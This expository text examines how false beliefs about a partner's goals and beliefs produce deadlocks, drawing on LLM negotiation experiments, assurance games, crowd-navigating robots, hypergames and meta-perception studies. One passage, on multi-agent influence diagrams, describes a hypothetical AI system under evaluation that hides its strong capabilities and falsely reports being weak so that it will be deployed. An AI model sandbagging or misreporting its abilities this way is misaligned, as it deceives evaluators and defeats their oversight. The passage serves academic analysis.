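Bazerman also reports that some of the pairs who did agree on a shared preference thought they had beaten the other side on that issue. In the job example, the employee might get her ten days of training and believe that she had forced the company to give in. This incompatibility error doesn't make her contract any worse, but it may give her too much confidence in her ability to persuade.

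Knowledge might not be enough, for several plausible reasons. One is that a negotiator can use a shared interest as a bargaining chip. If the employee knows that the company wants her to have training, she can pretend not to care about it and "concede" ten days in return for fewer weekend shifts. If the company does the same, both sides are arguing against what they want, and five days may look like a fair compromise. Each side is then giving the other a false belief about training that neither had at the start.

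A preference for equal shares could have the same effect. In *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation*, Thompson and DeHarpport (1998) found that friends high in communal orientation, roughly the tendency to attend to other people's needs in a relationship, were more likely to divide resources equally. If such friends also split the difference on an issue where both want the same extreme, such as ten days of training, both end up worse off.

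People may also fail to work out which agreement would be best. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) identifies two obstacles: this failure and the fear of exploitation, which keeps people from revealing their priorities. The study gave negotiators a language model as a trusted go-between, with which they could share information they would not tell each other. The go-between added terms about matters other than price, which people's own agreements almost never contained, and seldom proposed a different price. It had more information than either party and could also search for better terms, so its success doesn't show which obstacle was larger.

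### Tests with language models

To test a language model directly for the fixed-sum error, researchers could ask it to estimate the partner's points before any talks, then check whether the estimates mirrored its own points. Two studies from May 2026 instead tested what models do once they know what the partner wants.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models play the buyer and seller of a car. They bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. In some trials, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the partner's priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials of each kind with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In the Qwen3 results, a score of 0 means an agent did no better than its walk-away point,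 and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

| Who received the partner's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose by only about 5%. Sellers did worse when only they had this information than sellers who didn't have it.

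Cosentino and colleagues checked the reasoning that the agents wrote before each offer and found that they had not ignored the lists. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. Even agents without a list did better than chance. This is some evidence against a strong fixed-sum error, but the accuracy score doesn't show whether the wrong guesses were the opposite of the agent's own wishes.

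The agents failed at the next step, asking for something in return. When an agent moved towards what it thought the partner wanted, it usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior got about the same price as sellers who got their way, within 1,000 dollars on average. In the job example, the employee would learn that the company needs her early and agree to start on 1 March without mentioning her weekends.

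Cosentino and colleagues then gave the agents a template that required them to name one thing to give and one thing to ask for before each offer. This didn't help informed agents. Their contracts were about equally far from the nearest one that nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other (0.058 with the template and 0.053 without it, where lower is better), and the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. That rise may be partly chance, since the rate for agents with neither lists nor a template was 13% in one set of trials and 5% in another. Knowing the partner's wishes was of some use, as the lists alone reduced the distance from 0.084 to 0.053.

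*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) includes cases where the two agents' goals are fully compatible. The agents buy resources from a common stock to complete private projects. A project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, both get nothing. The experiments covered 720 games of four rounds with three models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Every scenario was one that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

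Agents with fully compatible goals reached the best joint result in 70.2% of rounds when they could talk, compared with 39.7% when they could not. They sometimes failed partly for the same reason as the two robots in the corridor. An agent may have several equally good plans, and some of these conflict with some of the partner's because they use the same wood.

Yao and colleagues then showed both agents the full details of each other's projects before the talks began. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, this had mixed effects.

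| Measure | Private projects | Revealed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agent had a mistaken picture of the partner or the plan | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an equal split that made the result worse | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Points earned, as a share of the best possible total | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Improvable plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
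| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The equal splits, the closest parallel to splitting the difference on training, nearly disappeared once both agents could see what the other needed. Mistaken beliefs almost vanished too, but the agents found the best joint result no more often. When their goals were fully compatible, their success rate fell slightly, from 69.4% to 64.4%. With everything visible from the start, pairs settled on an early plan and kept it even when a better one was available.

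The figures for mistaken beliefs and abandoned agreements are approximate, because they rely on another language model's labels, which agreed only moderately with those of people who checked 40 rounds. The number of best joint results doesn't depend on these labels, because the researchers could calculate the best result for each scenario. They did not test the developers' strongest models, which may be better at keeping to a plan or improving it.

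## False beliefs about what the partner will do

Agents who know exactly what their partner wants can still deadlock, because a partner's goals don't always determine what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls doubt about the other players' actions "strategic uncertainty" and distinguishes it from doubt about their payoffs. The two robots in the corridor faced strategic uncertainty, but their two ways of passing were equally good. The problem is harder when one solution is better for both agents but very bad for an agent whose partner doesn't join in.

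### The assurance game

Suppose two hospital robots, A and B, must each choose a job for the morning at the same time, without communicating. Moving a heavy bed takes both robots, but either can carry linen alone. The table lists A's points first and B's second.

| | B goes to the bed | B carries linen |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the bed** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A carries linen** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A robot cooperates by going to the bed and holds back by carrying linen. If it goes to the bed alone, it waits there all morning and achieves nothing. If it carries linen while the other robot is at the bed, it does slightly better than when both carry linen, because it has the lift to itself.

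This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, define it by the payoff order R > T > P > S, where a player gets R if both cooperate, T if only the partner does, P if neither does, and S if only the player does. Neither robot has a motive to exploit the other, so if A is sure that B will go to the bed, A wants to go too.

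But A may not be sure. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will go. A's expected points are then:

- for going to the bed, 9p + 0(1 − p) = 9p
- for carrying linen, 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p

Going is better for A if 9p > 7 + p, which means p > 7/8, where p is the probability A assigns to B going. If A thinks B is 80% likely to go, it expects 7.2 points from the bed and 7.8 from the linen, so it carries linen. Going gains A only one point if B also goes and loses it seven if B doesn't, so A should go only if it believes the odds that B will go are better than seven to one.

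For any assurance game, the threshold is

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give their own stag hunt the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, which puts the threshold at 1/2. The payoffs have the same order in both games, but in theirs an agent can be much less sure that its partner will cooperate and still do better by cooperating.

Beliefs about the partner can change which choice is best here, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where T > R > P > S. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, holding back earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does.

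### When the partner may be hostile

Suppose A isn't sure what B wants. A friendly B has the payoffs in the table. A hostile B prefers to hold back no matter what A does, as it would if moving the bed together were worth only 7.5 points to it. A thinks there is a 0.4 probability that B is hostile.

On the most favourable assumption, A expects every friendly B to go to the bed, so p is 0.6. A then expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points from going to the bed and 7 + 0.6 = 7.6 from carrying linen, so it carries linen. If B is in fact friendly but has the same doubts about A, both robots carry linen and each gets two points fewer than if both had gone to the bed.

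More generally, let h be the probability that B is hostile and q the probability that a friendly B would go. A should go only if

(1 − h) × q > 7/8

Even if q is 1, h has to be below 1/8. If h is 0.1, q has to be above 0.97. An agent with a small doubt about what the partner wants must therefore be almost certain about what a friendly partner would do. B could promise to go, but a hostile B might make the same promise.

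A's estimate of 0.4 may be reasonable. If four in ten of the hospital's robots are hostile, carrying linen is the right choice with a partner A knows nothing about, although A scores one point less whenever a friendly partner goes to the bed. A's opinion of B's goals matters only because it helps A predict B's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kadane and Larkey, who held that in a game played once, the only opinion a player needs is about what the opponent will do.

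### Beliefs that come true when agents act on them

A robot that expects its partner to hold back will hold back itself, which gives the partner a reason to do the same.

When two robots, A and B, choose simultaneously in a single round, A's belief about B can't influence B, because B sees neither the belief nor A's action before choosing. The belief comes true only if B happens to have a similar belief about A. Over several rounds, one robot's caution can make the other cautious too.

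Suppose the hospital has many robots, all friendly, and pairs them at random each morning. Each robot assumes the probability that its partner will go to the bed equals the share of robots that went the day before. If 90% went yesterday, a robot expects 8.1 points from the bed and 7.9 from the linen, so today they all go. If 80% went yesterday, it expects 7.2 from the bed and 7.8 from the linen, so today none go. From tomorrow on, every robot correctly expects its partner to stay away from the bed.

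These robots' later predictions are all correct. At the lift, A could end the deadlock by giving up its own false belief, but here it isn't enough for one robot to change its mind, because a robot that goes to the bed alone gets 0 points instead of 7. The robots have to become confident together.

Governments face a similar problem in the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. A state that arms only to defend itself makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour, unsure of the motive, arms too, which makes the first state's fears look justified. Both may prefer staying lightly armed together (9 points each) to an arms race (7 each), but staying lightly armed alone could be disastrous (0). Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Strong fortifications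 might raise the payoff for staying lightly armed alone from 0 to 5 and lower the threshold for cooperation from 7/8 to 2/3. Weapons that plainly serve only defence would make the neighbour less likely to think the state hostile.

### Whether the conflict is still only apparent

Suppose both robots are friendly and have the goal of getting the bed moved, but each is carrying linen because it expects the other to carry linen. Any conflict between them is arguably only apparent. The three-part test concerns the agents' goals and options, and a joint solution exists because both robots could go to the bed without giving anything up.

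Arguably, neither agent misunderstands the other. A predicts that B will carry linen, and B does, so A's choice is correct. The same holds for B. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Having both robots at the bed is also a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two equilibria they will reach.

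The procedure of Damm and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. If A knows that B is friendly, A's list and B's list each contain one plan for moving the bed, in which both go. The two parts fit together, so the procedure finds no believed conflict. It assumes that B will play its part in some plan that would serve B's goals, so it can't represent a B that wants to go but doesn't dare. If A thinks that B may be hostile, the procedure does find a possible conflict, because the plan fails in the worlds where B is hostile. But because it doesn't use probabilities, it would find one even if A put the chance of hostility at 1%, when cooperating might still be A's best choice.

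A may believe that B will carry linen, which is true. A may also believe that B would carry linen even if B were confident that A was going to the bed, which is true only if B is hostile. Raising both robots' confidence above 7/8 would get the bed moved if B is friendly, but no reassurance would if B is hostile. The conflict is therefore better called "apparent" when A mistakes a friendly B for a hostile one, even though A correctly predicts B's behaviour. If each robot knows that the other is friendly, they have a deadlock but not, strictly speaking, a believed conflict.

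### The freezing robot problem

A robot can often cross a crowded room only if people make room for it. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied planning software that ignores this. Once the crowd is complex enough, the software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, which they called the freezing robot problem.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everybody's exact path would keep evading people if it didn't expect them to cooperate. Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with the freezing. Engineers had tried to predict each person's path more precisely because the uncertainty grows quickly. If the planner assumes that each person will keep walking at about the same speed, its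 margin of error grows with every second it looks ahead, and the places where somebody might be soon cover the whole floor.

Suppose three people walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each takes up 50 centimetres, which leaves 90 centimetres free, split into four gaps of about 22 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide is coming the other way. It would fit if the people moved closer together, but it predicts that they will stay on their present course, which leaves no gap wide enough. The robot backs into a doorway, the people walk straight on, and its prediction is correct. The robot was wrong only about what they would have done if it had kept coming.

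This resembles the belief that a friendly B would never go to the bed. But the people in the corridor can see the robot and respond to it, so the robot doesn't have to wait for everyone's expectations to change at once. It can move forward slowly and watch whether they make room. It must not assume that they will, because someone could be injured if they don't.

### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

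Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built on a method from the 2010 work called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is used here as a probability distribution over whole paths, so it can represent many routes that a person might take. The method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

1. The planner forecasts each agent's path separately, including the robot's own.
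2. It considers combinations of paths, one for each agent, and multiplies their probabilities.
3. It multiplies the result by a factor that is small if any two agents come too close.
4. It finds the most probable combination, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in it.
5. It repeats all this with new observations.

In symbols, if f_R is the robot's path, f the paths of the people and z the observations so far, then

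p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f) × ∏ p(f_i | z)

The product runs over the robot and all the people, the factor ψ penalises closeness, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A much simplified case with one person shows the effect. Taken separately, the robot would go forward with probability 0.75 and otherwise stop, and the person would walk straight on with probability 0.6 and otherwise step aside. Let ψ be 0 if they would collide and 1 otherwise.

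| Robot | Person | Product of the separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes forward | Walks straight on | 0.45 | 0 |
| Goes forward | Steps aside | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Stops | Walks straight on | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Stops | Steps aside | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A planner that used only the separate forecast of the person would estimate a 60% chance of a collision and stop the robot. In the joint forecast, the most probable combination is that the robot goes forward and the person steps aside, so the robot starts to move.

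In the joint forecast, the robot's goal of going forward helps raise the probability that the person steps aside from 0.4 to 0.73. This is risky because the robot's goal won't make a person who is looking at a phone step aside. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction presumably doesn't describe real behaviour accurately. Frequent replanning gives the robot a chance to stop if the person doesn't start to move.

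### From a cafeteria to current planners

In a study published in 2013, Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd. Over about three months, they collected 488 completed runs from around 800 attempts. They compared the original method, an extended version that allowed for people having several possible destinations, a planner without a model of cooperation, a simple reactive planner, and a human operating the robot by remote control.

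The extended version performed about as well as the human operators at densities near one person per square metre. The planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version and more than twice as often as the original method. The reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. So a robot that doesn't expect people to make room may be slower and less safe.

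The numbers have two limitations. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which Trautman and colleagues thought had probably influenced the crowd. The extended version also used data on where people in that cafeteria tended to linger, which a robot in an unfamiliar place wouldn't have.

A forecast that people will make room can come true only if they notice the robot, so its appearance mattered too. At first it was a low platform with a camera and a laptop, and in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre hardly anybody noticed it. The researchers then gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well.

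Some later planners assume that the agents will share the work of avoiding a collision. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a standard baseline, each agent assumes that the other will do half of the avoiding, according to *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds. If two robots need 40 centimetres more space between them, each moves 20 centimetres to the side. The assumption is correct when both run the same software, but a pedestrian may do all of the avoiding or none of it.

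Freezing has remained a research problem. *TASC* still describes it as the result of not modelling how people make room. Another recent method, Frozone, tries to reduce it by steering the robot towards movements that suit pedestrians. It is unclear how well such planners cope with unfamiliar crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations don't report tests at controlled densities or at densities outside those used in development. Simulated crowds are also limited evidence on this question, because virtual pedestrians make room only as far as their programmers have decided. This applies even to the hardware test in *TASC*, where a real robot moved among virtual pedestrians.

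### Self-driving cars that get stuck

In 2009, a Google test car couldn't get through a four-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop and then take turns. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, according to *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a New York Times story published in The Irish Times. Google later programmed its cars to inch forward too, while looking for signs that the other drivers were letting them through.

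The story doesn't include what the software predicted. The car may have expected the other drivers to pull out in front of it, or it may have followed a rule to wait until everybody had stopped. Only the first would be a belief about what its partners would do. The remedy of moving forward could work in either case, because other drivers' response to a moving car is better evidence of what they will do than their behaviour while it stands still.

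Techdirt's *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice The Accidents* (2015) quotes a report of a closer parallel to the freezing robot. A self-driving Cadillac had to cross three lanes of dense traffic within about 140 metres. Its sensors detected the surrounding cars, but it "didn't know how to trust that drivers would make room", and the person supervising it had to take over. This is a journalist's description, not an analysis of the software.

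Caution can also change how other drivers behave. Bill Windsor, a safety expert at an insurance company, told the New York Times that the cruise control in his new Volvo kept a safe distance from the car ahead, and that drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the gap. A planner that leaves more space because it expects others to cut in may therefore encourage them to do so. The industry has been trying to correct for such caution. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Ludwick says that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

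Cars that seem to be waiting for one another may have stopped for another reason. In December 2025, a video of three Waymo cars blocking a street in San Francisco spread widely as a "standoff". Waymo said that two of the cars had touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street, and that it was investigating further (KTVU, *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). The third car was driving towards them and seems to have stopped because it detected them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). A minor collision may therefore have caused the blockage, without any car wrongly predicting what another would do.

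*First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about self-driving cars, describes a video from October 2026 in which Zoox, Waymo and Tesla cars face each other. A user-uploaded article on 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. According to the article, the person who filmed the video said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla reversed several times to let it through. The article attributes the standoff to different companies' cars having no way to negotiate with each other. That is plausible, since edging forward works only if another car gives way, but neither account includes an explanation from the companies. The cars may have misjudged each other, or there may have been too little room to pass.

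## False beliefs about what the partner believes

Two robots can each know that the other is friendly and still fail to move the bed. Suppose A and B again choose between the bed and the linen, with the same payoffs, so a robot should go to the bed only if it is more than 7/8 sure that the other will. Both are friendly, and each knows this about the other. But A wrongly believes that B assigns only a 0.6 probability to A being friendly.

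A reasons that even if such a B were certain that a friendly A would go to the bed, B would be only 60% sure of meeting A there, which is not enough for B to go. A therefore expects B to carry linen, so A carries linen too.

In fact, B has no doubts about A. B's action depends on what it believes about A's beliefs. If B assumes that A is as confident as B is, it may go to the bed and wait there alone all morning. If B knows what A thinks, it carries linen instead, and in both cases nobody moves the bed.

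A is right about B's goals and wrong only in a higher-order belief, which is a belief about what another agent believes. The mistake can also be at a higher level. Suppose A knows that B trusts it, but thinks B believes that A has doubts about B. A then reasons that B expects A to carry linen and will therefore carry linen too, so A should carry linen. There is no limit to the number of such levels, and a serious doubt at any of them can be enough to keep both robots away from the bed. Removing every doubt about friendliness makes going to the bed a reasonable choice but not the only one, because both carrying linen is still a Nash equilibrium.

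The procedure of Damm and colleagues leaves out beliefs about beliefs, so it can't represent A's mistake.

### Hypergames

In 1977, P. G. Bennett proposed a model in which each player has its own version of the game, and called it a hypergame. The versions may differ in who is playing, what each player can do and how each player ranks the outcomes. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, distinguish levels of hypergame by what the players know about each other's versions. For two players, A and B, they are:

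| Level | What the players know | Games in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everybody has the same version. | G |
| 1 | The versions may differ, but nobody is aware of it. | G_A, G_B |
| 2 | At least one player is aware that the versions may differ. | G_AA, G_AB, G_BA, G_BB |
| 3 | Players also have beliefs about what the other believes about the versions. | Eight games, such as G_ABA |

G_AB is what A thinks B's version is, and G_ABA is what A thinks B thinks A's version is. A combination of choices is a hypergame Nash equilibrium if it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in every game the table lists for that level.

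For a first-level example, suppose both robots are friendly but each believes the other is hostile. Moving the bed together would be worth only 7.5 points to a hostile robot, so the versions differ only in the first row. Each cell gives A's points, then B's.

| | True game | A's version | B's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to the bed** | 9, 9 | 9, 7.5 | 7.5, 9 |
| **Only A goes** | 0, 8 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
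| **Only B goes** | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| **Both carry linen** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

In A's version of the game, B does better carrying linen whatever A does, so A should carry linen too. B reasons the same way about A. Both carrying linen is the only equilibrium in each version, and therefore the only equilibrium of the hypergame. Yet in the true game, both could go to the bed and get two points more.

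Neither robot suspects that two versions exist. A falsely believes that B is hostile and that B knows A is friendly. When they meet over the linen, each sees exactly what it expected, so neither has a reason to revise its beliefs.

The case at the start of this section is a second-level hypergame because A believes that B's version of the game differs from A's own. Hypergames of this type use rankings instead of probabilities, so A's estimate of 0.6 has to be replaced with a certain belief that B thinks A is hostile. G_AB is then the right-hand column of the table, and the other three games are the same as the true game. Both robots going to the bed is an equilibrium in those three games but not in G_AB, where a hostile A would rather carry linen. Both carrying linen is again the only outcome that is an equilibrium in all four games, even though each robot knows that the other is friendly.

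This kind of equilibrium doesn't cover every likely outcome. Suppose only A is mistaken. B plays the true game and expects A to do the same. B may go to the bed while A carries linen. Each has a sensible reason, but the outcome is not an equilibrium in either version of the game.

### Working back from behaviour to beliefs

*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) presents a program that searches for beliefs that would explain a deadlock after it has happened. The program starts from the true game and the choices the players made. It generates the versions of the game that each player might have had in mind, discards those that don't explain the player's choice, and combines the rest into hypergames.

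Trencsenyi uses two standards for what counts as an explanation. The strong standard requires the observed outcome to be an equilibrium in both players' versions of the game. Under the weak standard, each player's own choice only has to belong to some equilibrium in that player's version. The weak standard covers the robot that waits alone at the bed, since going there is part of an equilibrium in B's version.

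One test is to explain why two players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where purely selfish players wouldn't. Trencsenyi allows players to be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, where a cooperative player cares about both sides' results. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if the player is altruistic or cooperative and believes the partner is too. Each player therefore has four possible combinations of own attitude and believed partner attitude, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 hypergames that all explain the same behaviour.

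The other test is the fall of France in 1940. The French command expected the Germans to attack either the Maginot Line or the north, and reinforced the north, but the Germans came through the Ardennes. The French version doesn't include that attack, so no outcome with it can be an equilibrium there, and Trencsenyi therefore uses the weak standard. With the French version held fixed, and assuming that whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other, the only German belief the program found to fit was that the French would move north. This agrees with a 1979 analysis by Bennett and Dando, who assumed that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan.

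If the hospital robots deadlocked by both carrying linen, the method would reveal very little about their beliefs. In a robot's version of the game, both robots may be friendly, only A, only B, or neither. Both carrying linen is an equilibrium in all four versions, so all 16 pairs of versions explain it, including those in which the robots really are hostile. Under the strong standard, only one pair explains why both would go to the bed, the pair in which both versions have two friendly robots. A deadlock therefore reveals less about the robots' beliefs than cooperation does.

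Trencsenyi's language for describing hypergames is limited to two players who each make one choice. The method explains choices only after the fact, so it doesn't help a robot decide what to do.

### Influence diagrams with incomplete information

Agents may also disagree about who can see what. An influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what depends on what and what each agent observes before it decides. Ordinary diagrams for several agents assume that everybody knows the diagram is correct, knows that everybody else knows this, and so on. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption. (A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram.)

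In their example, a human tests an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it can report either level. It gets 1 point if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true level and is testing for honesty. The human gets 1 point for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

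The system believes a different diagram applies. It thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, can't see the system's true capability level, and would get 1 point for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. A strong system therefore pretends to be weak, and the human notices and doesn't deploy it. The strong system believes that its goals conflict with the human's, but they don't actually conflict, since both would have got 1 point if it had been honest.

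To represent this, Foxabbott and colleagues use subjective diagrams, each consisting of an ordinary diagram and, for each agent, probabilities over which subjective diagram is the true one. This case needs only two, S_H and S_A. S_H is the true one, and in it the human is certain of S_H while the system is certain of S_A. In S_A, both are certain of S_A. Because every belief is about one of these two diagrams, they specify the whole endless chain of beliefs, including the system's belief that the human shares its view of the test.

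Most models of incomplete information can't represent these beliefs because they assume a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have since learned different things. The system gives S_H a probability of 0 in both diagrams, so a common prior would have to do the same, and then the human could never have become certain of S_H.

A game tree shows a game as a branching sequence of moves. Foxabbott and colleagues' main theorem is that any of their models can be converted into a game tree with incomplete information and no common prior, and vice versa, without changing what any agent expects to gain from a strategy. Their diagrams therefore describe the same situations as such trees, but more compactly. It also follows that a finite model has a Nash equilibrium if no agent forgets what it has seen or done.

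Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour here because it only requires each agent to respond well to the others' strategies, given its own beliefs. An agent may still expect others to act foolishly given their own beliefs and goals. In one equilibrium of the example, the system expects the human to decide at random, although it believes the human has good reason not to.

Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a method for agents whose chains of belief end somewhere:

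1. At the deepest level, assume a fixed strategy for the other agent.
2. Work out the best response to it.
3. Use this response as the fixed strategy one level up, and repeat until the top.

Suppose the system thinks the human expects honest reports. It then expects the human to deploy any system that reports low capabilities, so it always does so. The human foresees this and deploys the system only if the report is true. On average the system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and the human gets 0.9, compared with 1 each if the system were always honest.

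The answer can depend entirely on the strategy assumed in the first step. If two friendly robots know all about each other's goals, then whichever strategy is assumed, going to the bed or carrying linen, is also the best response at every level. A robot therefore can't use the method to work out which of the two equilibria to expect. The method also takes the agents' beliefs as given, and Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate it only with this hypothetical test.

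### How hostile people think the other side is

Psychologists call beliefs about how others see us meta-perceptions. Lees and Cikara studied them in 4,282 people across seven experiments and a survey in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (2019). In the first experiment, 408 American Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by making the other party's governors disclose their taxes. Some participants rated how much they disliked such a move by the other party. Others estimated how much members of the other party would dislike such a move by the participants' own party.

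People overestimated the other side's dislike with an odds ratio of 4.5, which would turn a true average of 50 on the 100-point scale into an estimate of about 82. The error was almost as large when the parties were called only "Party A" and "Party B". In a later experiment with 536 people, matched to the US population, the odds ratio was about 2.1, which would turn 50 into 68. These participants also overestimated how much members of their own party would dislike the other party's move, but by less, so part of the error isn't specific to opponents.

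The exaggeration didn't appear in every case. When 499 people read about a party doing something that helped the other side, their estimates were about right. In an experiment on conflicts between men and women, women overestimated men's objections, but men's estimates of women's objections were close, mainly because the women objected more strongly. Lees and Cikara point out that people may play down their own dislike when asked, which would make accurate estimates look exaggerated.

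Lees and Cikara tested whether correcting the belief helps by telling some of 1,122 people how negative the other party's reaction really was. On a 100-point scale, these people's agreement that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process was about 4 points lower than that of people who received no new information. The effect was larger for those who had been more wrong. It was no longer detectable when 73% of the participants answered again a week later, though Lees and Cikara thought this follow-up probably had too few people to detect an effect.

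Ruggeri et al. (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated the two main experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local political or ethnic division in each. People significantly overestimated the other side's negativity in every country except Sudan. The correction was tested in ten countries and significantly reduced suspicions of obstruction in nine. The table shows five of the ten. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and people often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

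| Country | Actual negativity | Estimated negativity | d | Suspicion without correction | Suspicion with correction | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 45 | 84 | 2.40 | 84 | 60 | 0.87 |
| Sweden | 45 | 74 | 1.65 | 63 | 49 | 0.52 |
| United States | 46 | 69 | 1.34 | 60 | 53 | 0.28 |
| Serbia | 44 | 65 | 1.06 | 68 | 67 | 0.05 |
| Germany | 51 | 62 | 0.63 | 66 | 57 | 0.37 |

The exaggeration was large almost everywhere, but the correction usually had a small or moderate effect. The largest effect, in Puerto Rico, comes from only 52 people. Ruggeri et al. measured the exaggeration mostly in unpaid volunteers, so the averages may not represent whole countries.

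Both studies measured opinions but didn't test whether people then cooperated. This matters in an assurance game because a more accurate belief doesn't change behavior unless it crosses the threshold. If A learned that B was 80% sure of A's friendliness instead of 60%, A would still expect B to carry linen.

Other work suggests that these beliefs increase hostility. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. The link reported in their title could arise because people who feel hated become hostile in return, creating a vicious circle, but also because hostile people assume that the other side feels as they do. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites experiments in which accurate information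 reduced dehumanisation of the other party and support for partisan violence. These experiments are better evidence that the belief itself has an effect.

Contact with the other side may also help. In a dissertation covering Britain, Turkey and Northern Ireland, Guvensoy (2025) found that people who had more positive contact with the other group judged its attitudes more accurately. This is a correlation, but *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* describes an experiment in which contact reduced dislike between the two sides, at least in the short term.

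The other side's hostility is real, however. In *Why partisans feel hated*, a study that surveyed Americans twice, Democrats and Republicans rated each other only about 18 to 22 on average on a "feeling thermometer", where 100 is the warmest. Most people thought the other party rated theirs even lower, but correcting that belief would still leave two parties that dislike each other.

### How many levels to model

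Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis stop at the third level, citing evidence that people's strategic reasoning seldom goes deeper. When players move in turn, the game also limits how many levels they need. *An abstract approach to reasoning about games with mistaken and changing beliefs* (Löwe and Pacuit, 2008) models players who choose moves by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Each player needs a belief about what the next player will do, which depends on what that player believes about the one after, and so on until the game ends. Players therefore never need a chain of beliefs longer than the longest path through the game.

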